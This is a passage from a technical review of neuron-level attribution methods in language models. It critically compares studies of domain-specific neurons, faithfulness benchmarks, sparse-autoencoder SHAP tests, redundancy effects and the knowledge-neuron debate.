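Han and colleagues also tested directly whether similar prompts explain the overlap. They sorted the tasks into four groups, first by neuron overlap and then by each of four measures of prompt similarity. They scored each grouping by how well it matched the four domains, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

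| Basis for grouping tasks | Agreement with the four domains |
|---|---|
| Neuron overlap | 0.78 |
| Sentence meaning (SBERT embeddings) | 0.39 |
| Average word meaning (GloVe embeddings) | 0.36 |
| Shared vocabulary (TF-IDF) | 0.12 |
| Qwen2.5-32B's own input embeddings | 0.04 |

A separate analysis tested whether belonging to the same domain still predicted neuron overlap after controlling for the similarity of the prompts. It did with all four measures of similarity, but the coefficient was only 0.14 when the measure was sentence meaning, compared with 0.38 to 0.47 for the other three. The meaning of the prompts may therefore account for a good part of the overlap, though not all of it.

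These controls compare only the prompts, so similarities between the answers could still explain some of the overlap. Many of the formal-reasoning tasks have numerical answers, so neurons that promote number tokens could appear on several of those tasks' lists. Some of the overlap extends to arithmetic written out in words, which is harder to explain this way. The prompt templates could also be a cause, since seven of the nine physical tasks use the same template with two worked examples and three of the social tasks use a similar one. Testing the neurons on new physical questions with a different template and different types of answer would help rule out both explanations.

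### Where the neurons are

The four studies disagree about which layers contain the most important neurons.

| Study | Location |
|---|---|
| Onami and colleagues, Gemma models | Middle feed-forward layers |
| Onami and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B and Olmo-3-7B | Attention queries and keys, from the first layer to about two thirds of the way through |
| Onami and colleagues, GPT-OSS-20B | Attention queries and keys, from early to late layers |
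| Onami and colleagues, Qwen3 models | Feed-forward neurons, queries and keys in all layers |
| Han and colleagues | Middle to late feed-forward layers; language neurons also in early layers |
| Chen and colleagues, Llama-2-7B | Middle feed-forward layers, and some near the end |
| Tanwar and colleagues | Not reported for the ablated neurons; the share of active neurons generally rises with depth |

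Chen and colleagues give two different ranges for the middle layers. Their heatmap shows regions for school subjects in layers 10 to 15 of 32, while their neuron count is highest in layers 15 to 18 and around layer 30. The heatmap adds up scores instead of counting neurons, so a few high-scoring neurons could account for the difference. Neurons for particular languages are more spread out.

In Onami and colleagues' results, the location of important neurons seems to depend more on the model than on the domain, at least with this method. The same seven tasks produced different patterns in different models, and within each model the pattern was broadly the same for all seven, including translation. Onami and colleagues suggest that earlier researchers found important neurons in the middle feed-forward layers because they used short, simple inputs, whereas legal and medical questions are long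 and complex, but this explanation doesn't fit their own results very well.

The results disagree partly because the researchers scored different units. Han et al. and Chen et al. scored only feed-forward neurons, so they couldn't have found the concentration in attention that Onami et al. report.

Han and colleagues score neurons on minimal pairs only at the last token, which probably also favors later layers. In an addition problem, both prompts end with an equals sign, so the earliest neurons at that position receive nearly the same input. Activations there can differ only after attention has brought over information about the changed digit. An early neuron that processes the digit at the digit's own position gets no score.

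The same reasoning could explain why language neurons also appear in early layers. In at least three of the eight language tasks, the changed word is the last one before the answer, as in "Grace noticed that" and "Grace noticed those", so neurons in the first layer can respond to the difference. Han and colleagues interpret the early language neurons as evidence that the model parses the text first and reasons about it later. That may be true, but their design would tend to produce this pattern even if it weren't. Moving the changed word earlier in the language prompts would test this.

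Deleting common neurons also affects where the important neurons appear to be concentrated. Chen and colleagues found their common neurons mostly in the top layer, so deleting them makes the middle layers stand out more. Onami and colleagues deleted the units shared by all seven tasks. In Llama-3.1-8B, the remaining units for four of the tasks became more concentrated in the middle feed-forward layers. In the Gemma models, the existing concentration there became clearer. GPT-OSS-20B had no shared units to delete, and its most important units remained in attention.

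## Tests against known causes and measured effects

Ablation studies show that removing high-scoring neurons usually damages the model. That alone doesn't show that the scores are accurate, because a method can be wrong about most neurons and still rank a few essential ones highly. A stricter test compares the scores with each unit's separately measured effect, or with a cause the researcher planted in the model.

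### What a fair test needs

The measured effect should come from a different calculation than the score. A test that removes one neuron at a time, for example, favors gradient × activation, as Dhamdhere and colleagues warned. But the test should measure the same output that the scores explain. Otherwise, a poor match could mean either that the scores are wrong or that the two outputs depend on different neurons.

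Researchers should also measure the effects on examples that were not used for scoring, as Onami and colleagues do. Otherwise, neurons that ranked highly because of quirks in the scoring questions would make the ranking look better than it is.

The random neurons used for comparison should include the same number from each layer as the selected set and have activations of similar size. Many neurons are close to zero on any given input, and setting them to zero changes almost nothing, so removing a random set may seem harmless only because most of its neurons were inactive. Layers matter because zeroing a neuron in an early layer affects every later layer, while zeroing one near the end can change little besides the next prediction.

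### Scores read from a neuron's output

An early comparison of neuron scores shows why activation size is a poor guide. Yu and Ananiadou (2023), in *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, tested eight "static" scores, which need one ordinary run of the model and no gradients. Their own score measures how much a neuron's contribution raises the log probability of the correct answer:

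$$\log p(w \mid x+v) - \log p(w \mid x)$$

Here $w$ is the correct answer, $v$ is the vector that the neuron adds, and $x$ is the token's vector just before the feed-forward block adds its output. To get the probabilities, the method skips the remaining layers and converts each vector directly into a prediction.

They used questions whose answers were languages, capitals, countries, colors, numbers or months, and kept those the model already answered fairly well. For each question, they set the ten highest-scoring feed-forward neurons to zero and ran the model again. The table gives the average probability of the correct answer.

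| Score used to pick ten neurons | GPT2-large | Llama-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No ablation | 7.1% | 21.5% |
| Increase in log probability | 3.4% | 9.2% |
| Log probability from the neuron's vector alone | 3.6% | 10.8% |
| Increase in probability | 3.7% | 10.0% |
| Activation × 1/rank of the answer | 4.0% | 13.0% |
| 1/rank of the answer | 5.8% | 18.1% |
| Length of the neuron's fixed vector | 7.1% | 21.3% |
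| Activation × length of the fixed vector | 8.1% | 22.6% |
| Activation | 8.6% | 22.9% |

"Rank of the answer" is the answer's position when the neuron's fixed vector is used to rank all possible tokens. Ablating the ten most active neurons made the right answer slightly more likely. Yu and Ananiadou suggest that these neurons may promote competing answers.

The test favors the winning score because that score estimates a change in the log probability of the answer, and the test ranks scores by how far ablation lowers that probability. The comparison also omits gradient and causal methods, a limitation that Yu and Ananiadou acknowledge.

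A score that skips the later layers can also miss neurons that matter because they activate other neurons, rather than pushing toward the answer directly. Yu and Ananiadou looked for these "query neurons" with a separate score, which measures how closely a neuron's output matches the input pattern that activates an important later neuron. Setting 1,000 query neurons in the shallow feed-forward layers to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by about 95% in both models. The best static score, the increase in log probability, would have missed most query neurons because they didn't rank among its top 1,000.

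Zeroing 1,000 random neurons lowered the probability by only 1.1% in these experiments. However, if those neurons were mostly inactive or came from layers that matter less, they were a weak baseline.

### Randomized weights and planted information

A simpler check is to test whether a score depends at all on what the model has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo and colleagues (2018) tested methods that highlight the important parts of an image. They replaced a trained network's weights with random values, starting with the layers nearest the output, and compared the highlighted regions before and after. With some methods, such as guided backpropagation, the regions hardly changed. Those methods were mostly tracing edges and shapes in the image, which are the same whatever the network has learned.

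The check has to be adapted for neurons, because if we randomized the whole model, neuron 500 of layer 10 would have nothing in common with the original neuron 500, and we would learn nothing from a change in its score. We could instead randomize only the layers above the neurons being scored, which would keep their activations the same but completely change their gradients. If the ranking stayed the same, it would mostly reflect how active the neurons are rather than how they affect the answer. Gradient × activation can fail this way because activation is one of its two factors.

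The check could also apply to whole domains. If the top neurons for law and for medicine formed equally separate groups in a trained model and a randomized one, the grouping would come from the text. Han and colleagues' comparison with GPT-2 follows similar logic, although it uses a weak model instead of a random one.

A method can pass the check by responding to the weights and still rank the neurons badly. Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023) set a harder test in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?* They trained only a small, known set of a model's weights to store a new piece of text, then checked whether attribution methods could find those weights. In a second test, they removed the neurons that each method selected for a text the model had memorized during its original training, and measured how much of the text the model forgot.

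The two tests ranked five methods consistently, and those adapted from pruning did well on both. All five showed some ability to find the right place, but even the best picked neurons that weren't specific to one memorized text, so removing them also affected the model's memory of others.

When researchers plant text in a model by training only a few chosen neurons, they know exactly which weights changed. But the model may also rely on unchanged neurons to produce the text, such as those that turn a prompt into a form the changed weights respond to. A test that counts only the changed neurons as correct would penalize a method for finding these other real causes. Planted text is also concentrated in fewer neurons than most knowledge is, so a method that finds it may not work as well for law, which a model learns from many documents with no restriction on which weights can change.

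### SHAP scores for sparse-autoencoder features

Researchers can test the scores without planting a known cause by changing one unit at a time and checking whether the scores predict the effects. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) did this in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* for the features of a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of fixed vectors, called features, with only a few active at a time. Researchers often prefer features to neurons because one neuron may respond to several unrelated things. In this experiment the autoencoder had 32,768 features and rewrote the vector that GPT-2 Small produces after layer 7.

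The experiment had four steps.

1. Train a classifier, or probe, to tell positive from negative movie reviews using the features at the last token. One probe was linear and the other was a small neural network. They were right 76.1% and 73.5% of the time.
2. Score each feature by its contribution to the probe's output, using SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient × activation. The baselines came from 100 training sentences.
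3. Change one feature, convert the features back into a vector, and let the rest of GPT-2 run. The measured effect is the change in GPT-2's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word.
4. Compare the ranking by score with the ranking by effect. For importance, the comparison ignores signs. For direction, it includes them.

Xie and Al-Moubayed used held-out sentences for both the attribution and the interventions. They compared each edited run with one in which they converted the vector to features and back without an edit, to separate the effect of the edit from the autoencoder's errors.

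The main comparison covers the 116 features that had a nonzero weight in the linear probe and were active in at least 5% of sentences. A fixed amount, proportional to the feature's usual activation, was added to each feature at the last token. A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect ranking, and 0 would mean no relationship.

| Probe | Score | Importance | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | SHAP, integrated gradients, gradient × activation | 0.256* | −0.054 |
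| Linear | Probe weight | 0.096 | 0.410* |
| Neural network | SHAP | 0.279* | −0.157 |
| Neural network | Integrated gradients | 0.278* | −0.046 |
| Neural network | Gradient × activation | 0.197 | −0.031 |
| Neural network | Size of the first-layer weights | −0.011 | – |

\* Significant after correction for the number of tests.

The three attribution methods share a row for the linear probe because they give identical scores whenever the output is linear. Their scores could differ for the neural network, where their rankings by score size correlated at 0.42 to 0.80. They agreed with one another much better than any of them agreed with the measured effects. Two methods can be wrong in the same way, so their agreement isn't evidence that either is right.

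Even the significant correlations are weak. A correlation of 0.28 accounts for only about 8% of the variation in rank, and some of that correlation may come from activation size. Features with larger activations tend to get larger scores, and in this experiment they also received a larger push. The probe weights, which don't depend on activation size, barely predicted importance.

Xie and Al-Moubayed also drew 20 features at random ten times, and none of the 150 tests on these smaller sets was significant after correction. This isn't strong evidence against the scores, because even before correction, a sample of 20 features would reach significance only about one time in five if the true correlation were 0.27. For the linear probe, the average correlation for importance across the ten draws was 0.264, close to the result for all 116 features.

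### Why the average scores lost their direction

None of the attribution methods predicted whether strengthening a feature would push GPT-2 toward "wonderful" or "awful", although the linear probe's weights did so moderately well. A probe weight is the gradient of the linear probe, so this fits the impossibility theorem, under which gradients can reveal the direction of a small change but complete and linear methods can't. The way the scores were averaged offers a simpler explanation. For the linear probe, feature $j$ in sentence $x$ gets the score

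$$\phi_j(x) = w_j\,(x_j - \mu_j)$$

where $w_j$ is the probe's weight, $x_j$ is the feature's activation and $\mu_j$ is its average over the 100 baseline sentences. Averaging over the 2,000 test sentences gives

$$\Phi_j = w_j\,(\bar{x}_j - \mu_j)$$

where $\bar{x}_j$ is the feature's average over the test sentences. The two sets of sentences are random samples from the same collection, so $\bar{x}_j$ and $\mu_j$ should be nearly equal. What remains is mostly sampling error, which is about as likely to be negative as positive. Multiplying the weight by this error scrambles its sign. The size of $\Phi_j$ still carries some information, since the error tends to be larger for features that vary more.

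Signed neuron scores can cancel in the same way if a researcher averages them over legal questions and takes the baseline from other legal questions.

Xie and Al-Moubayed compared the average scores with each sentence's own scores on 100 sentences, this time setting features to zero. For each sentence, they included the top 20 features by its own scores and the top 20 by the average scores.

| Probe | Features compared | Quantity | Sentence's own scores | Average scores |
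|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | All | Importance | 0.414 | −0.269 |
| Linear | Active only | Importance | 0.202 | 0.285 |
| Linear | Active only | Direction | 0.144 | −0.311 |
| Neural network | All | Importance | 0.345 | −0.223 |
| Neural network | Active only | Importance | 0.077 | 0.371 |
| Neural network | Active only | Direction | 0.094 | −0.438 |

Among the features active in a sentence, the sentence's own scores rank importance no better than the average scores for the linear probe, and worse for the neural network. They seem far better when the comparison includes all 116 features, because only about 23 are active in a typical sentence and setting an inactive one to zero has no effect. Unlike the average scores, a sentence's own scores reflect which features are active. Matching activation size in tests on neurons keeps this difference from being mistaken for a better ranking of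 importance.

The individual scores keep their advantage for direction, and Xie and Al-Moubayed conclude that averaging destroys information about direction. But the correlations of 0.144 and 0.094 are still low. Much of the gap comes from the average scores' negative correlations, which may be partly due to chance. All 100 sentences share one set of averages, so if sampling error gave several important features the wrong sign, that error would recur in all 100 sentences. Repeating the test with a different set of baseline sentences would show how much of the gap remains.

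### Inserted and deleted sentiment

A weak correlation could also mean that the experiment can't detect good scores. To check, Xie and Al-Moubayed compared sentences before and after a known edit. They either deleted the only word that expressed a sentiment or added "it was" and a sentiment word to a neutral sentence. GPT-2's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" moved in the expected direction for 77% of deletions and 70% of insertions, so the measurement works but is noisy.

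They then tested whether the scores could pick out the features whose activations had changed. They measured this with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen changed feature scores higher than a randomly chosen comparison feature. Random guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5.

| Edit | Score | AUROC | Correlation with ablation effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion | Sentence's own SHAP scores | 0.792 | 0.536 |
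| Insertion | Average scores | 0.792 | 0.458 |
| Insertion | Probe weights | 0.610 | 0.167 |
| Deletion | Sentence's own SHAP scores | 0.520 | 0.254 |
| Deletion | Average scores | 0.509 | 0.163 |
| Deletion | Probe weights | 0.503 | −0.099 |

Xie and Al-Moubayed conclude that attribution detects the presence of an influence better than its absence. They suggest that a deletion spreads changes over many features, with each change too small to notice.

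The two edits differ in other ways, though. The inserted clause always comes at the end of the sentence, next to the token where the experiment reads the features, whereas a deleted word may be anywhere. The insertions are also nearly identical, so they probably change many of the same features each time. That would explain why the average scores, which are the same for every sentence, do as well as the individual ones. The ablation test has another problem with deletions, because it removes features from the edited sentence. A feature that was active only because of the deleted word is already off there, so removing it can't show what it did before. Deleting the added clause from the longer sentences would be a cleaner test, since it would exactly reverse the insertion.

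The study's larger limitation is that the scores explain the probe, while the interventions measure GPT-2. With a linear probe, a feature's SHAP score in a given sentence is exactly how much the probe's output would fall if the feature were set to its baseline average, so the individual scores can't be wrong about the probe. Their weak match with GPT-2's behavior must come from other differences, such as the probe relying on different features than GPT-2 uses to predict the next word. The results are a good reason not to treat a probe's explanation as an explanation of the model, but they are weaker evidence about scores that explain the model's own output, as in the studies of legal and medical neurons. The results also come from one layer of one small model, on one task.

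### The faithfulness curve

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller et al., 2025) scores rankings by their effect on the model. It covers 12 combinations of model and task, using models from GPT-2-small to Llama-3.1-8B. The tasks include completing a sentence with the right name, simple arithmetic, and multiple-choice science questions. Each example is paired with another that has a different answer and supplies the activations to swap in.

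To test a ranking, a researcher keeps the top $k$ parts of the model at their normal activations and gives all the others their activations on the partner input. Let $D_k$ be the resulting difference between the model's raw scores for the correct answer and for the partner's answer. With $N$ parts in total, the faithfulness of the top $k$ is

$$\mathrm{Faith}(k) = \frac{D_k - D_0}{D_N - D_0}$$

Faithfulness is 0 when every part has its swapped-in activation and 1 when the model is intact. The faithfulness curve plots this value from the top 0.1% of parts to all of them. The benchmark's main score, the circuit performance ratio (CPR), is the area under that curve.

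The test measures whether the top parts are enough to produce the answer, whereas most domain studies remove the top neurons to see whether they are necessary.

Arora and colleagues used the benchmark to test Matryoshka attribution, which learns a ranking by repeatedly swapping activations during training. It scored 5.6 on the public leaderboard, which uses a secret test set, and the runner-up scored 1.95. The Matryoshka entry ranks the connections between parts of the model, but they also extended the benchmark to individual feed-forward neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, scored separately at each token. The new tasks include four on subject-verb agreement and four on arithmetic (addition, and calculations with months, weekdays and hours).

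On the four arithmetic tasks, attribution patching was no better than a random order at ranking attention heads and whole feed-forward blocks. Its CPR was 0.14 on every task, compared with 0.17 to 0.18 for a random order and 0.91 to 1.20 for integrated gradients. A CPR of 0.14 means that faithfulness was negative at some point on the curve. Any ranking reaches a faithfulness of 1 once it includes every component, and that final rise alone would contribute about 0.25 if the curve never fell below zero.

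The failure doesn't extend to neurons. The next table averages the results for the four arithmetic tasks. Arora and colleagues introduced compactness as an alternative measure because of problems with CPR.

| Method | Heads and blocks: CPR | Heads and blocks: compactness | Neurons: CPR | Neurons: compactness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.18 | 0.03 | 0.25 | 0.02 |
| Attribution patching | 0.14 | 0.02 | 1.21 | 0.34 |
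| Integrated gradients | 1.09 | 0.49 | 1.13 | 0.52 |
| Differentiable binary masking | 0.91 | 0.42 | 3.48 | 0.23 |
| Node Pruning | 1.12 | 0.38 | 2.80 | 0.17 |
| Matryoshka attribution | 1.52 | 0.50 | 5.94 | 0.49 |
| Matryoshka attribution, trained more on small sets | 1.43 | 0.50 | 3.13 | 0.54 |

Differentiable binary masking and Node Pruning are mask-learning methods. They train a switch for each part, with a penalty that favors turning most switches off.

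For neurons, attribution patching and integrated gradients have similar CPRs, with individual tasks ranging from 1.00 to 1.60 for attribution patching and from 0.99 to 1.41 for integrated gradients. The two methods may differ more on whole blocks because swapping a block's output is a much larger change than swapping one neuron's, so a gradient measured at the starting point is more likely to misestimate the effect. In the benchmark's original tasks, Arora and colleagues did find that the weaker gradient methods disagreed with Matryoshka attribution about feed-forward blocks but not about attention heads.

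How well attribution patching works also depends on the task. On subject-verb agreement, it ranked heads and blocks almost as well as integrated gradients did, with CPRs of 1.10 to 1.26 against 1.10 to 1.27. It fails on arithmetic, which a test on grammar alone would not have shown.

### What the area under the curve rewards

Arora and colleagues criticize CPR for two reasons, even though their method scores highest on it. First, faithfulness can be far greater than 1 because the difference between two raw scores has no upper limit. Keeping the neurons that favor the right answer and swapping out those that oppose it can make the model more confident than usual. A CPR of 5.94 means that, averaged along the curve, the partly swapped model preferred the right answer several times as strongly as the intact one. Second, high values at some sizes can hide sizes at which the model gives the wrong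 answer.

The other problem is that the area depends mostly on very large sets. Half of it comes from sets containing 50% to 100% of the parts, and less than 1% comes from sets containing 1% or less. Onami and colleagues select 0.5% of units and Han and colleagues select 0.1% of neurons, so a CPR is almost no use for judging rankings used in that way.

Compactness deals with both problems. It replaces faithfulness with the share of examples on which the model still prefers the right answer, which can't exceed 1. It also measures the area on a logarithmic scale, so going from 0.1% to 1% of the parts counts as much as going from 10% to 100%. The made-up rankings below show the difference. In each, faithfulness and accuracy jump from 0 to 1 at the size given.

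| Ranking | CPR | Compactness |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the right answer from the top 1% onward | 0.99 | 0.72 |
| Gives the right answer from the top 10% onward | 0.93 | 0.38 |
| Same as the previous row, but with a faithfulness of 2 at 20% and 50% | 1.53 | 0.38 |

The third ranking needs ten times as many neurons as the first, yet it has by far the highest CPR.

On real neurons, Matryoshka attribution loses most of its lead when the methods are compared by compactness. In the arithmetic tasks it scored 0.49, slightly below integrated gradients at 0.52. The version trained more on small sets reached 0.54, but its CPR was about half as high. Attribution patching was clearly behind integrated gradients, at 0.34, because it needs more neurons to recover the right answer. On subject-verb agreement the gap was smaller, at 0.59 to 0.63 against 0.66 to 0.69. The compactness results favor integrated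 gradients, and they are the more relevant ones for a study that selects a small fraction of neurons.

One advantage of raw-score differences, as Arora and colleagues note, is that they can show a partial effect too small to change which answer the model prefers.

Matryoshka attribution also benefits from training on the same quantity that CPR measures. When Arora and colleagues trained it to raise the log probability of the right answer instead, its average CPR for heads and blocks over ten tasks fell from 1.67 to 1.26, while its average compactness stayed at 0.52. Much of its lead in CPR therefore comes from optimizing that measure, not from finding a smaller set of parts that can do the task.

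The rankings also depend on what replaces the removed activations. When Arora and colleagues repeated the tests with zeros, the gradient methods that had done well with swapped-in values performed much worse. AttnLRP, which changes the gradient rules for transformer components, did much better than the expected gradients method. A method that does well with swapped-in activations may therefore not work when neurons are set to zero, as in Onami and colleagues' study.

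### Measured effects and known neurons

Arora and colleagues found that ranking heads and blocks by their directly measured effects worked less well than ranking them by integrated gradients. They tested this on the benchmark's 12 original combinations of model and task. When they swapped out one part at a time and ranked the parts by the damage, the average CPR on the validation data was about 1.15, compared with 1.30 for integrated gradients with ten steps. When they started with every part swapped out and restored one at a time, the average was only 0.28, about as bad as a random order.

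Both procedures measure real causal effects, but their results differ because parts interact. In the earlier example of $f = ab$, removing either neuron destroys the effect, but restoring only one does not bring it back. A part therefore has no single effect, and a score that predicts one measurement well may predict the other badly, so researchers have to specify which intervention a faithfulness test uses.

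Arora and colleagues also tested whether their rankings recovered neurons already known to matter for the four arithmetic tasks. Feucht and colleagues had used interventions to find a group of neurons in layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B that help compute the answer. With suitable training settings, Matryoshka attribution ranked these neurons very highly and recovered them at least as well as integrated gradients did, but with a different optimizer setting it did no better than chance.

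The mask-learning methods also recovered the known neurons no better than chance, although their CPR was two to three times that of integrated gradients on the same tasks. Their compactness, a measure that emphasizes small sets, was much lower than that of integrated gradients, so in this case compactness was a better guide than CPR to which methods would find the known neurons.

However, a list of known causes can be incomplete or wrong. Feucht and colleagues' list covers only one layer, so a method gets no credit for finding important neurons elsewhere. In GPT-2-small, researchers had described a group of attention heads that work together to complete a sentence with the right name. Arora and colleagues found that the methods consistently ranked one of these heads low, a backup that takes over when others fail. Another head in the group ranked high with Matryoshka attribution and the mask-learning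 methods, but near the bottom with integrated gradients and even with direct interventions on single heads. Disagreements like these could come from errors in the methods or in the published list.

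## Redundancy, shared neurons and spread-out knowledge

Even a perfect scoring method can find domain-specific neurons only if the model has some. It might instead use the same neurons for law and medicine, or have several sets of neurons that can each do the same job, so that removing one set does little harm.

### Domains that can be decoded but not removed

Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detachable*, looked for domain-specific neurons in eight domains. Four were academic subjects: quantitative reasoning, biomedicine, elementary science, and a group of humanities and social sciences that includes law. The other four were English, Spanish, Chinese and computer code. They tested three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters and 939,008 feed-forward neurons in total.

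Their scores measure how active a neuron is, not how much it affects the output. If $M_{d,n}$ is the average absolute activation of neuron $n$ on text from domain $d$, the neuron's domain share is

$$\sigma_{d,n} = \frac{M_{d,n}}{\sum_{d'} M_{d',n}}$$

With four domains, a neuron equally active in all of them has a 25% share in each. To reach the paper's 60% threshold, a neuron must be 4.5 times as active in one domain as it is on average in the other three.

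For the subjects, they measured activations on the question without the answer options. In a pilot that included the options, the model's representations at the last token grouped by the answer letter it was about to give, not by subject. The multiple-choice format could affect Onami and colleagues' lists in the same way.

Armstrong and colleagues first exclude the 0.1% of neurons with the highest average activation across all domains (about 230 to 460 per model). Removing these neurons harms every domain, so including them would make any list look more important than it is. They then rank the rest by share, set each domain's top 2% to zero, and subtract the damage caused by zeroing an equal number of random neurons.

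| Result | Subjects | Languages and code |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons with a share above 60% | None | 0.65% to 1.14% |
| Average damage to the neurons' own domain | 0.121 to 0.181 in accuracy | 1.82 to 3.37 nats |
| Average damage to the other domains | 0.031 to 0.076 in accuracy | −0.060 to 0.006 nats |

A nat is a unit of log probability. A drop of 1.82 nats means the probability the model gives to the correct next token falls to about a sixth of its former value on average, and a drop of 3.37 nats means it falls to about a twenty-ninth. The clearest case was Chinese in Mistral-7B, where removing the Chinese neurons lowered the log probability by 8.58 nats on Chinese text and 0.013 on English.

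A linear classifier could still identify a question's subject from the model's activations more than 85% of the time, but the researchers found no set of neurons they could remove without also harming the model's performance on other subjects.

The paper calls the damage across subjects flat, which is a little too strong. Assuming it reports accuracy on a scale from 0 to 1, removing a subject's neurons lowered accuracy by 12 to 18 percentage points on that subject and by 3 to 8 on the others. For three of the subjects, the paper reports similar losses inside and outside the subject, so most of this gap must come from elementary science, where removing the neurons harmed performance on all four subjects.

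The absence of neurons above 60% is weaker evidence than the ablations. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 10 on the word "plaintiff", which makes up one token in 100 of legal text, and 0.1 on every other token. Its average activation is about 0.2 on legal text and 0.1 elsewhere, so its legal share is only 40%, even though it responds a hundred times as strongly to "plaintiff" as to any other token. A neuron can also be equally active in every domain but affect the answer in only one. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that gradient-based scores might find neurons that their own scores miss. Han and colleagues used gradients and much larger models, and found partly separate groups of neurons for physical and formal reasoning.

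### Why code separates and biology does not

According to the paper, domains separate when their training data consists of different tokens. Chinese text and computer code share little vocabulary, so training on one repeatedly adjusts parameters that the other rarely uses. Questions about biology and physics have similar grammar and many of the same words, so training on them adjusts the same parameters. The results fit this explanation but don't test it. A test would require training models on data divided in different ways.

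If the explanation is right, Onami and colleagues' LexEval list might harm performance only on LexEval because the questions are in Chinese. But the list overlaps with their other legal lists, which suggests that language isn't the only reason.

Whether neurons look specific to code also depends on which domains code is compared with. The code neurons look specific when the other domains are English, Spanish and Chinese, but not when mathematics is included. Removing them lowered accuracy on GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems, by 16 to 24 percentage points more than removing random neurons did, although the problems are in English. Han and colleagues put code, arithmetic and logic in one domain from the start.

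Removing the Chinese neurons also lowered Llama-3.2-3B's score on GSM8K by 10 points, but Qwen2.5-1.5B's by only 1.3. Armstrong and colleagues attribute such differences to the amount of Chinese mathematics in each model's training data. That would mean Llama was trained on more Chinese mathematics than Alibaba's Qwen, which seems unlikely. With only 150 test problems, a difference of 10 points is about two standard errors and could be noise.

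### Compensation by later layers

A neuron can matter in the intact model and still appear unimportant in an ablation test, because other parts of the model make up for its loss. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) studied this in a 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla. It measured each layer's importance in two ways, using prompts that ask for facts, such as which sport a named athlete plays.

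- Direct effect: how much the layer's own output adds to the raw score of the model's preferred answer, ignoring any influence on later layers.
- Total effect: how much that score changes when they replace the layer's output with its output on another prompt and let the later layers respond.

For most prompts and layers, the total effect of ablating a layer was smaller than the layer's direct effect. The researchers had expected it to be at least as large, since ablating a layer could also disrupt the layers after it. The two measures were poorly correlated except near the end of the model.

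To find out why, they ablated one attention layer at a time and measured the direct effects of the other layers again. In their examples, a later attention layer contributed more than before, which they named the Hydra effect. Some late feed-forward blocks, which normally lower the preferred answer's score, also lowered it less. The model was trained without dropout, a technique that switches off random units during training, so dropout can't explain the effect. The compensation was incomplete, because ablation still lowered the answer's score on average.

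The effect on gradient scores depends on how the backup responds. Suppose neuron $a$ has an activation of 2 and directly contributes 2 to the output, and a later neuron contributes more as $a$'s activation falls.

| Backup | Output | Effect of ablating $a$ | Gradient × activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responds in proportion | $a + \tfrac12(2-a)$ | 1 | 1 |
| Responds only when $a$ is below 1 | $a + \max(0, 1-a)$ | 1 | 2 |

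In both cases the output falls from 2 to 1, a drop of half the neuron's direct contribution. The gradient reflects the first backup because that backup responds to small changes. It doesn't reflect the second, so the score is twice the actual damage. Neurons with high scores can therefore be harmless to remove.

McGrath and colleagues ablated whole layers, so their results don't show how often models compensate for a few missing neurons. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found a related process in intact models. They measured the cosine similarity between what neighboring layers add to a token's vector. Cosine similarity is 1 if two vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. In five of seven model families, the average was about −0.2. At that value, if the two contributions are equally long, the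 second layer cancels about a fifth of what the first one added.

The models learn this correction during training. It was absent from OLMo 7B after 5% of its training and began to appear after 21%. It is more frequent on numbers, dates and punctuation than on most ordinary words, so it may affect arithmetic more than prose. When Patrawala and colleagues changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer's correction changed roughly in proportion. This resembles the first backup in the table, so gradients should handle it reasonably well. Scores that ignore later layers will overestimate contributions that the next layer partly cancels.

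### Different neurons for the same fact

Some backups are already active before anything is removed. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons*, call these degenerate knowledge neurons, after a term in biology for different structures that can perform the same function. In their example, a fact is linked to ten neurons. Suppressing only neurons 1 and 2, or only neurons 3, 4 and 5, hardly changes the probability of the right answer, but suppressing all five makes it much lower. Each set may also support other facts, so removing either one could still affect those facts.

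Checking every combination of $k$ neurons would take $2^k$ tests, so they search only for pairs. They suppress each high-scoring neuron alone and keep the ones that make little difference. They then suppress these neurons two at a time and record the pairs that cause a large drop. They find such pairs in BERT and GPT-2 as well as in multilingual versions of BERT and GPT, so learning the same fact in several languages can't be the only reason the pairs exist.

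The search begins with neurons that already have high integrated-gradients scores, which can exclude some backups. If the method uses a separate path for each layer, a neuron whose backup is in another layer gets no credit, because the backup stays fully active along the whole path. Searching only for pairs also misses larger sets, including the five neurons in the paper's example.

A pair can also pass the test even if neither neuron is a backup for the other. Suppose each neuron adds 2 to the log-odds of the right answer, regardless of what the other does, and the log-odds are 4 with both active. Removing one neuron lowers the probability from 98% to 88%, and removing both lowers it to 50%. Removing both lowers the probability by far more than twice as much as removing one, although the neurons contribute independently. Measuring log-odds instead of probability would help distinguish this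 case from real redundancy.

When two neurons have real redundancy, like the backup neurons described earlier, both ablation and gradients give them misleadingly low scores, so a researcher may leave both off the list. If only one is on the list, ablating the whole list will also make that neuron look irrelevant.

### The dispute over knowledge neurons

In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) popularized the idea that a few neurons hold a particular fact. They scored feed-forward neurons by applying integrated gradients to fill-in-the-blank questions. Suppressing the neurons they found weakened the model's expression of the fact, and amplifying them strengthened it. They also noted that researchers still knew little about how such neurons interact.

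As Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) describe in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, the search keeps neurons that score at least 20% of the maximum on at least 70% of the prompts for a fact. It then raises or lowers the 70% requirement until two to five neurons remain. The small number of neurons per fact is therefore partly a result of the procedure.

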